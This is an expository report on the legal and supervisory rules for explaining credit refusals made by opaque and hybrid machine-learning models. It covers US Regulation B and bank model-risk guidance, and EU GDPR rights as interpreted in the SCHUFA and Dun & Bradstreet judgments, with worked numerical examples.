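FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) reports one of the larger tests of tools that produce reasons for credit refusals. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to evaluate tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. The researchers used the tools to answer the same questions about the same underwriting models, so that any differences in the answers came from the tools. They assessed fidelity, meaning whether the factors a tool identified drove the model's predictions, and consistency between tools. The tasks included producing the reasons for refusal letters, checking for unfair lending and, in the 2023 update, meeting banks' requirements for managing model risk.

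In the study, some tools reliably identified the important factors, but no tool was best at every task, and the results depended on which tool a lender chose and how it was set up. A lender can't cite the study as proof that its own letters are accurate. It would have to run similar tests on its own model.

Consistency matters legally because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. When Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same loan refusal, the two top-three lists had no factor in common. If all six factors were principal reasons, a letter based on either run would have left out three of them. If only one list was right, a letter based on the other would have been false. A lender could reduce the risk by running the method many times and averaging the results, or by reporting only factors that stay near the top, but it would then need a plan for applicants with no such factors.

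An accurate list of reasons can also be useless to the applicant who gets it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* measures the chance that an applicant could get approved by changing a given factor. In its tests on lending data, the usual explanation methods often highlighted factors that the applicant could not use to change the result, and they produced reasons for some people who had no way of getting approved. Regulation B doesn't forbid this, because it requires a lender to report what counted against the applicant, whether or not she can change it.

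### Two-part systems

Lenders combined different ways of deciding long before anyone proposed hybrid models, typically by scoring an application and then having an employee review it. Under the commentary, the reasons for a refusal in these systems "must come from the component of the system that the applicant failed". If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the application passed scoring and an employee then refused it, the reasons must be factors that the employee reviewed, even if the score had used the same factors. If the score fell in a "gray band" that leads to neither approval nor refusal, and an employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both components.

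This is the closest existing rule to one for hybrids, although it concerns a score combined with human judgment rather than two pieces of software. By analogy, if a lender's opaque model refused an applicant, the lender could not use its readable rules to find something unfavourable in her file and give that as the reason, because those rules did not decide her case.

The gray band corresponds to the middle range in Wang and Lin's scoring design. The lender would have to give an applicant in that range reasons from both the readable score and the opaque model. A low readable score would supply some of them, but the lender would still need to find out which factors affected the opaque model's output.

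### High coverage with half the refusals unexplained

Suppose a lender's hybrid model decides 10,000 applications:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by readable rules | 6,500 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Decided by the opaque model | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The rules decide 80 per cent of applications but supply reasons for only half of the refusals. This is because they handle the easy cases, which here are mostly approvals. Three-quarters of the opaque model's decisions are refusals, compared with fewer than one in five of the rules' decisions.

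The rules' share of the refusals could be lower still. If $C$ is coverage and $r$ is the share of all applicants refused, the share of refusals that the rules decide, $C_R$, can be as low as

$$C_R^{\min}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-C}{r}\right).$$

If a lender's rules explain 80 per cent of its credit decisions and it refuses 30 per cent of applicants, the rules may explain as few as one-third of the refusals. Among 10,000 applicants, they could explain from 1,000 to all 3,000 refusals. Raising coverage to 95 per cent could still leave 500 refusals without a readable reason.

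The law does not forbid the lender to use the opaque model for the other 1,500 refusals. The commentary does not prescribe a method for identifying the reasons for a refusal, so post hoc reasons are lawful if they are accurate. But if the lender's method named the right factors 90 per cent of the time, about 150 applicants would get inaccurate reasons. The lender would still owe them accurate ones, but it could not tell which applicants they were.

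The lender could instead have its staff decide those 1,500 cases. The reasons would then have to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. This works if the employee decides from the file herself. If she mostly follows the opaque model's score, the case looks more like the gray band, and reasons taken only from her notes would omit something that influenced the decision.

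### Letting the opaque model only approve

Another possibility is to use the opaque model only for approvals. It would approve the same 500 applicants as before, and a readable scorecard would decide the remaining 1,500. If the scorecard refuses 1,200 of them and approves 300, the lender now refuses 2,700 people in total and has a readable reason for each. But it also makes 300 loans that the opaque model would have refused, some of which will presumably go bad.

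This design can leave a refusal only partly explained. The lender refuses someone only when the opaque model declines to approve her and the scorecard also turns her down, whichever runs first. Suppose two applicants get identical scorecard results, with high card balances as the main problem, and the opaque model approves only one of them. The other receives a letter citing her card balances. The letter is accurate, and she would have passed the scorecard with lower balances. But an applicant with the same balances got the loan because the opaque model approved him. The scorecard's reason is no longer a sufficient explanation in the sense that Frost and colleagues use, since two people can share it and get different decisions.

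When the scorecard refuses an applicant and the opaque model doesn't reverse the refusal, it is unclear whether she failed one component or both, because neither Regulation B nor its commentary deals with this arrangement. The lender could argue that the scorecard refused her and the opaque model only declined to make an exception. Her lawyer could answer that the opaque model was her last chance of approval, and that the gray-band rule calls for reasons from both parts of the system. The lender's argument is stronger if the opaque model rarely approves anyone. It is weaker if the model approves, say, half the people the scorecard would refuse, because the model would then account for most of the difference between approved and refused applicants near the cutoff.

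A counteroffer of $6,000 to an applicant who asked for $10,000, or of a much higher interest rate than she requested, may amount to a refusal of substantially the amount or terms she wanted. Under Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to give her a statement of reasons if she accepts or uses the credit. Otherwise, it has 90 days from the counteroffer to notify her of the adverse action.

Suppose the opaque model gives 200 of its 500 approvals on the terms requested and makes counteroffers to the other 300. If 180 people accept and 120 do not, the lender must give each of the 120 reasons that can only come from the opaque model, and it can't know in advance who they will be. It may prefer to send a combined counteroffer and adverse action notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that this avoids a second letter if the applicant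 declines. The lender would then need reasons for all 300 at the outset.

The 180 who accept worse terms may never get reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act usually requires the lender to give them a different notice if it relied on a consumer report and their terms are materially worse than the best terms available to a substantial proportion of its customers. This notice discloses that the report affected their terms, names the agency that supplied it, and lists their credit score and its key factors, but it does not include the lender's own reasons for the price. Someone who asked for specific terms and got them has no right even to this notice, unless the lender set those terms after seeing the report.

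An approve-only rule could therefore move the unexplained decisions from refusals to pricing, where the duty to explain is weaker. To avoid this, a lender could let the opaque model approve loans only for the amount and on the terms the applicant requested, or have readable rules set the terms of every loan. It would also need to avoid using the opaque model to cut existing customers' credit limits, since a change to existing terms can also be an adverse action.

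### The law in December 2026

The CFPB addressed opaque models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 rejected the argument that a lender may omit specific reasons because its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them. Circular 2023-03 covered the agency's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. A lender could not tick the closest reason on the list if the real reason was something else.

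The agency withdrew the circulars in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would read the law, and they may fear enforcement somewhat less, but the withdrawal created no exception for them. The statute still gives applicants the right to specific reasons, the regulation still bans citing a failed score, and the official commentary still requires the reasons to be accurate.

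The CFPB revised Regulation B more substantially in April 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes in the new rule, which took effect on 21 July: it eliminated the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule left the notification duties unchanged, and in late August the commentary still contained the comments on scoring and two-part systems.

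The loss of the effects test also affects hybrid models. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. A group whose members mostly ended up with the opaque model might have used the test to challenge the design of the gate. Regulation B no longer supports such a claim, although it still prohibits intentional discrimination. Each refused member of the group still has a right to reasons, but no individual letter would reveal the pattern. The change may not be final. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in its guide that a lawsuit pending in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the rule.

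In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The article added that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If it came from a consumer reporting agency, the lender must identify the agency. If it came directly from a landlord, the Fair Credit Reporting Act instead lets her ask in writing for the nature of the information. In both cases, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to tell her if her rental history was a principal reason for the refusal.

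States can add their own duties. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, covered lending and other important decisions. It required businesses to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, describe how the AI system contributed, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The state has since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

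## Bank supervision in which explainability is a matter of degree

While a refused applicant wants to know why she did not get a loan, a bank supervisor wants to know whether borrowers will repay and whether the bank would notice if its model stopped predicting that well. Such a failure can go unnoticed in an opaque model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that insurance supervisors worry that, if nobody understands an insurer's model well enough, the insurer could underprice some risks and not notice until the losses reach its balance sheet.

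A bank can check whether a model predicts defaults accurately by counting them, without explaining any of the model's decisions. Explaining every decision would not settle that question for the supervisor. Suppose the opaque part of a lender's hybrid model approves 500 loans and predicts that 4 per cent of the borrowers, or 20 people, will default. One borrower's default shows very little, because some people with a 4 per cent risk do default. But if 45 default, the predictions were almost certainly too low, because chance alone would rarely produce more than about 30 defaults unless something like a recession hit many borrowers at once.

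Counting works less well for refusals. If the same model turned down 1,500 people, the bank usually would not learn how many of them would have repaid. An explanation of how the model works is therefore still of some use to a supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, took this view in 2001, when it warned that a black box that a bank's staff did not understand well would give no confidence in the bank's credit ratings or estimates of default.

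### How American supervisors assess a model

Model risk management is how a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is usually called SR 26-2.

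Under the guidance, a bank judges a model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the assumptions behind it and any weaknesses in its data. Materiality combines exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and purpose, which is what the bank uses the model for. The bank can measure exposure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

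Three invented models show how the parts combine:

| Model | Inherent risk | Materiality | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model that picks customers for a marketing email | High | Low | Record it and watch for wider use |
| Readable scorecard for a $5 billion loan portfolio | Low | High | Rigorous |
| Opaque model for the same portfolio | High | High | Most rigorous |

Opacity matters in this scheme mainly as a form of complexity, and a bank does not have to do much about an opaque model if little depends on it.

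Explaining more of its decisions can count in a bank's favour, because an opaque model that decides 20 per cent of applications creates less exposure than one that decides them all. But the number of decisions can understate that exposure when the opaque model handles larger loans. If readable rules approve 6,500 loans averaging $10,000 and the opaque model approves 500 averaging $100,000, the opaque model accounts for 7 per cent of the loans but 43 per cent of the money.

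The readable rules might not count as a model. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and they exclude deterministic rule-based processes that are not based on such theories. A rule that a loan officer wrote from experience would probably fall outside the definition. The rules in Wang and Lin's hybrids are harder to classify, because a program learned them statistically but a bank could argue that two short rules are not complex. The agencies also want banks to consider how models depend on one another, which suggests that a bank should examine the gate too, because an error there would send the wrong cases to the opaque model.

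The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed. They could ask how an opaque model performs on people unlike those in its training data, or why the bank needs it when a scorecard is available, without having to trace how the model reached its decision on each applicant.

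### Interpretability as one kind of evidence

Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, though an urgent business need may justify using it sooner, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance divides validation into three parts.

In the first, conceptual soundness, the bank reviews the model's design, assumptions, data and development tests. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory may not always be practical, and they suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better for some models. A bank can therefore offer a SHAP ranking for its whole portfolio or a comparison with another model as evidence.

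The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened, as in the example of the 45 defaults. The third, ongoing monitoring, continues while the model is in use, because changes in customers, products or markets can make a sound model unreliable.

Validators could check the opaque part of a hybrid by running a readable scorecard on the same 2,000 applications and studying the cases where the two disagree. They could also use SHAP to look for influential factors that make no business sense and later compare predicted with actual defaults. SHAP's instability may matter less here than in a refusal letter, since the strongest predictors kept their rank in the Taiwanese credit card study.

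### What changed from the 2011 guidance

SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. In August 2026 two of the agencies adopted a rule that uniformly defines an unsafe or unsound practice. According to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026), the rule is part of an effort to focus examiners on material financial risks and compliance with the law. An examiner who wants to stop a bank from using an opaque model will probably need to identify a material financial risk or a violation of law, not just a missing explanation.

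The older guidance covered more banks and was more detailed. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applied it to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with adjustments for size and complexity.

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervised | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
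| Models | Quantitative methods, including some that relied on expert judgment for their inputs | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or purely rule-based processes |
| Effective challenge | Depended on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence and standing |
| Validation | Detailed procedures and separate reporting lines | The same three parts, with more freedom over how to carry them out |
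| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |

Smaller banks may still find the new guidance relevant if they use many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for thorough documentation of a model's theory and logic, generally supported by published research and industry practice. Developers were to explain the method in detail, including its limitations. A bank would find that easier for a scorecard than for a model that combines hundreds of facts in ways nobody specified. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the 2011 guidance with the new version and lists procedures that the agencies left out, including checks on computer code and the analysis of cases in which staff overrode a model.

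The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners that contained a more specific test of explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, if a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet required the bank to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. Examiners were also to assess whether the bank had considered explainability when it rated the model's risk.

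### Generative AI and the promised consultation

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can act by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are to rely on their general risk management for these systems. In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI. The law firm Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), took the plan as a sign that formal guidance would follow. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not indicate that the agencies have published the request.

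In a framework dated 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) told its examiners how they may approach such systems. The framework, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the authority a bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start payments might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting, so examiners could ask a bank harder questions about the system it understands better.

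According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one factor in that classification, alongside others such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how it affects customers. The framework places no new requirements on banks and leaves their existing legal duties unchanged. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, had set a stricter standard in *AI and Central Banking* (2025), where he said that decisions based on generative models must be explainable and replicable, and acknowledged that developers still struggled with both.

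Banks below $30 billion are still likely to be asked about their use of AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that federal examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners.

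### How much explanation is enough

A supervisor who finds a model explainable "to a certain extent" still has to decide whether that extent is enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the threshold depends on the context and on what the person assessing the model needs. They note the irony that the models hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation, because supervisors expect banks to apply stricter checks to riskier models and opacity raises a model's risk rating.

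The first proposal is fairly conventional. For critical decisions, supervisors could require either inherently explainable models or opaque models used with sufficiently informative explanation methods, probably several at once. Banks would set a standard of explainability for each use and document how they had met it. A developer who preferred a complex model to a simple one would have to justify the choice, for example by testing both on substantially different inputs.

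The second proposal would let supervisors waive part of the standard. A bank could use a complex model that fell short on explainability if its performance was "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also have to compensate with other safeguards:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
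- continuous monitoring of its outputs, with better data controls and human oversight
- circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- for high-impact uses, readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears

A waiver of this kind could cover a bank's duties to its supervisor, but an American lender would still have to give reasons to the applicants it refuses, because a statute requires it.

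Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and a bank with riskier assets needs more of it. Some banks estimate those risks with their own models, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to do so. If such a model makes loans look safer than they are, the bank may hold too little capital to survive its losses. The paper suggests restricting complex models to certain types of risk and loan, or applying a stricter "output floor" to their results.

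The output floor in Basel III, the current international standard, limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA), the total from which supervisors calculate its required capital. Once fully in force, the floor is 72.5 per cent of the figure that the standard formula gives:

$$\text{RWA}=\max\bigl(\text{RWA}_{\text{model}},\;0.725\times\text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\bigr).$$

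Suppose the standard formula gives $100 million and the bank's model gives $60 million. The floor raises the model's figure to $72.5 million. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank must hold $5.8 million instead of $4.8 million. If the supervisor set the floor for opaque models at 85 per cent, the bank would need $6.8 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model, but it doesn't help a borrower whom the model wrongly refuses.

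### Safeguards for unexplained decisions

In a July 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors sets out a longer list of options. An insurer could use only simple, explainable models, or use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. It could also allow complex models only with an explainability tool such as SHAP or LIME. If the risks are high or the tool is too limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model instead.

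Other safeguards apply once a complex model is running. If the model cannot give enough confidence in new or unexpected conditions, the insurer should make sure the model fails safely or passes the case to a person. If the insurer can't achieve the level of explainability it wants, it should consider human oversight and guardrails such as tighter data management, and document them.

A home insurer whose model was trained only on houses might receive an application for a houseboat. The software could decline to quote a price and send the application to an underwriter. This handles cases that look unusual, but not an ordinary-looking house that the model misprices with high confidence, because nothing triggers the handover. An underwriter who reviewed that case anyway would need some basis for questioning the model's price, such as a price from a simpler model.

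The United Arab Emirates has a much stricter rule for models that banks buy from other companies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under its central bank's 2022 standards, a third-party model is not fit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Better accuracy or closer monitoring would not make up for the lack of understanding. The rule could exclude a lot of software if supervisors elsewhere copied it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on third-party models.

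The effect of the Emirati rule depends on what full understanding means. A bank might know a model's design, training data and test results without being able to say why it refused a particular person. If that knowledge is enough, the rule mostly stops suppliers from keeping secrets. Otherwise, it comes close to banning opaque models from outside suppliers.

Other countries are more flexible. Under the 2011 American guidance, a bank with limited information about a supplier's model could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Under SR 26-2, regulators still expect banks to validate such models and develop an understanding of them. Japan accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. Canada's 2023 draft guideline, E-23, said validation should ensure that a model was understandable to "relevant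 stakeholders", which allows different explanations for different people. Singapore's principles on AI in finance give customers ways to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review.

### Whether opacity buys accuracy

The argument for tolerating some opacity is that a more accurate model may let a bank avoid more bad loans and approve some applicants whom a simpler model would wrongly refuse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning complex models that perform well could therefore work against consumer satisfaction and financial stability. They also cite the Dutch financial supervisors, who point out that banks that calculate capital with their own models must produce plausible and intuitive results, but that AI sometimes produces an unintuitive estimate that turns out to be better than a traditional model's.

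Some data support the argument. On the home-equity records that Schwartz and colleagues used, the opaque model would make about 340 more correct predictions per 10,000 applications than a decision tree that decided every case. Google, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI services to banks, argues that extensive testing of outcomes should be the main way to satisfy regulators that a model is sound.

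But the gain is often small. On Schwartz and colleagues' German loan data, the readable tree did almost as well as the opaque model. Canada's financial supervisor and the Global Risk Institute note in a 2023 report, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Rudin argues that complex models often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones when the data consist of well-organised, meaningful variables, which describes most credit files.

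A small gain is also hard to prove. Suppose a bank tests an opaque model and a scorecard on 300 past loans, and they disagree on 33 of them. The opaque model is right on $b=18$ of those and the scorecard on $c=15$, so the opaque model is one percentage point more accurate overall. A standard test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{3}{\sqrt{33}}\approx 0.5.$$

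Statisticians usually look for a value of about 2 before ruling out luck, so this bank has no real evidence that its opaque model is better. With 30,000 loans and the same proportions, the value would be about 5.2 and the advantage would be clear. The supervisor would still have to decide whether an advantage of one percentage point counts as "significantly better" for a waiver.

Even a large test can miss problems that an explanation might expose. Suppose a bank trains a model on data from years when lenders offered payment holidays, so that many struggling borrowers had no missed payments on their records. The model might learn to give missed payments little weight and still do well on other loans from the same years. A validator who could see that weight would have reason to question it straight away. If the bank relied on outcomes alone, it might not discover the mistake until the holidays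 had ended and borrowers began to default on the new loans.

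## European credit scores: the right to learn how one's own data were used

In the European Union, a person can ask a company how its software used her personal data to refuse her credit. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so it applies to phone companies and employers as well as banks. The company must give an explanation to each person who asks, no matter how many of its other refusals it can explain.

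### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

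Article 15 adds the right to an explanation. Someone subject to such a decision can ask the controller, the organisation responsible for using her data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

*OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because its customers chose whom to lend to.

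The Court rejected that argument. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The remaining question was whether the score significantly affected the woman. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

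Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the lender generally could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains. An agency whose scores play this role therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided one.

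### How human involvement changes the position

A lender can keep a decision outside Article 22 by having a person make it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the result. If an employee approves whatever the software proposes, the decision still counts as automated.

After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency's legal position also depends on how its customers use its scores. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the score in that case counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. An agency could produce the same score for two lenders and make an automated decision for only one of them.

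This could have an odd effect on a hybrid model. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 people low scores, 500 from readable rules and 500 from an opaque model. A lender automatically refuses 495 of the people scored by the rules. For those scored by the opaque model, its staff investigate each application from scratch and approve 200.

| Source of the low score | People | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
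| Readable rules | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Opaque model | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Both | 1,000 | 795 | 79.5% |

If a court looked at the two groups separately, it would probably find that only the readable scores determined the result. People with readable scores, which the agency could easily explain, would then have a right to an explanation, while people with opaque scores might not, although a member of staff would have considered their cases. If the court looked at all 1,000 together, it would have to decide whether 79.5 per cent was close enough to "almost all". The judgment does not settle which approach is right.

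*On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, calls the Court's interpretation rather wide but argues that most partly automated decisions still fall outside Article 22. It gives the example of a public body that uses software to select people for a fraud investigation, which its officials then carry out. Article 86 of the EU AI Act may cover some of these cases, because it gives a right to an explanation where other EU law does not.

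### What the company has to explain

A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the information it gave her, her credit standing was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. The customer sued again. A second court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

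- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information the company had to disclose under EU law.

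In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must give a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used a person's data to reach a particular result. The table shows how the judgment applies to several things a company might send.

| What the company provides | Is it enough? | Paragraph |
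|---|---|---|
| A complex formula | No | 59 |
| A detailed description of every step | No | 59 |
| A statement that the model is too complex to explain | No | 61 |
| A plain account of the procedure and principles, from which the person can tell which of her data it used | Yes | 58, 61, 66 |
| A statement of how far different data would have changed the result | Possibly | 62 |
| A refusal to explain because of a trade secret | No, an authority or court must decide | 74–76 |

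The Court rejected bare formulas and step-by-step descriptions because a person needs to understand the reasons for a decision before she can give her view of it or contest it. Suppose a model consists of 500 small decision trees, each of which checks four facts about an applicant. A complete record of her case would contain the results of 2,000 checks. The record would be accurate, but she would be unlikely to find a mistake in the decision by reading it.

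A simple explanation must also describe the calculation that was actually used. The Austrian court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer was untrue, because the phone company had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if the refusal was based on a different, "actual" assessment, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached that assessment and why it differed from the one it had given her. She could also ask for the actual credit profile. If she only wanted to check whether her data were correct, she could rely on the general right of access to personal data, whatever Dun & Bradstreet disclosed about its logic.

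A lender that combines readable rules with an opaque model would also have to describe the calculation it actually used, so it could not cite the rules to explain a refusal that came from the model. The American commentary on two-part credit systems has much the same effect.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the company's position because it generally excluded access if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret.

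The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. Trade secrets can't justify withholding everything from her. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data, as the list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted might have.

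This procedure works well for a model that is secret but simple, since a judge could read a scorecard in private and check the company's summary against it. If the model were too complicated to follow, the judge could still have an expert test the company's claims by running the model on altered data.

A company may also be able to explain a simple model without revealing most of it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a method for models made of readable rules. A competitor could try to copy such a model by submitting many invented applications and collecting the explanations. To make this harder, the method gives each refused applicant a true explanation that applies to as few other people as possible.

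Say a rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. An applicant aged 20 who meets that rule might hear that the lender refused her because her income is below $5,000 and she is 20 or under. This is true of the model, since it refuses everyone who fits that description, but it does not reveal that older people with the same income get refused too. If $f_r$ is the set of conditions in the rule and $e$ the set in the explanation, the method solves

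$$\min_{e}\ \mathrm{supp}(e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_r\subseteq e,\quad |e|\le l,$$

where $\mathrm{supp}(e)$ is the number of people in the training data who fit the explanation and $l$ is the most conditions it may contain. If 400 people in the data have incomes below $5,000 and only 30 of them are 20 or under, the longer explanation gives away the model's decision for 30 people instead of 400.

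Zhong and colleagues call this explanation faithful because the lender could have split its rule into two, one for each age group, without changing any decision. But the applicant could easily conclude, wrongly, that her age mattered, and might wait until she turned 21 to apply again. A European court seems unlikely to accept an irrelevant condition as one of the principles "actually applied", particularly if it led someone to contest the decision on the wrong ground.

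### When the opaque model made the decision

After an opaque refusal, a hybrid lender can tell the applicant what data it used, why none of its readable rules covered her case, and that a statistical model then estimated her risk of default from the records of earlier borrowers. It can also disclose that it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 6 per cent and that hers was 9 per cent. These disclosures describe the procedure, but the lender cannot explain how the model got from her data to 9 per cent.

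Parts of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggest that this may be enough. The Court wrote that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and it cited the 2018 guidelines, under which a company need not give a complex explanation of its algorithm. But the Court also wrote that the right covers the result as well as the mechanism, and that people must be able to understand the reasons that led to a decision. Apart from the personal data and the score, the lender would give the same account to every applicant the opaque model refused. That account does not explain why this applicant's own data produced a high score.

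Counterfactual statements could fill some of that gap. In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The lender can do this by rerunning the model on altered data:

| Change to the applicant's data | Estimated risk | Result |
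|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Refused |
| Card debt of €2,500 instead of €4,000 | 5.5% | Approved |
| No missed payment | 7.5% | Refused |
| Two more years at the same address | 8.5% | Refused |
| No missed payment and two more years at the same address | 5.5% | Approved |

If the missed payment is an error in her file, the table shows that correcting it would not have been enough, so she needs another ground to contest the refusal. The last row shows why a lender that changes only one fact at a time can miss something important. A model that uses 100 facts has 4,950 possible pairs, and many facts can change by different amounts, so the lender has to choose which changes to test and which to report.

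The lender also has to run the whole hybrid system each time it tests a change to the applicant's data, because the change may mean that a readable rule, rather than the opaque model, decides her case. With three more years as a customer, for example, she might have met a rule that approves people automatically. If the lender tested only the opaque model, it could wrongly tell her that those years would have made no difference.

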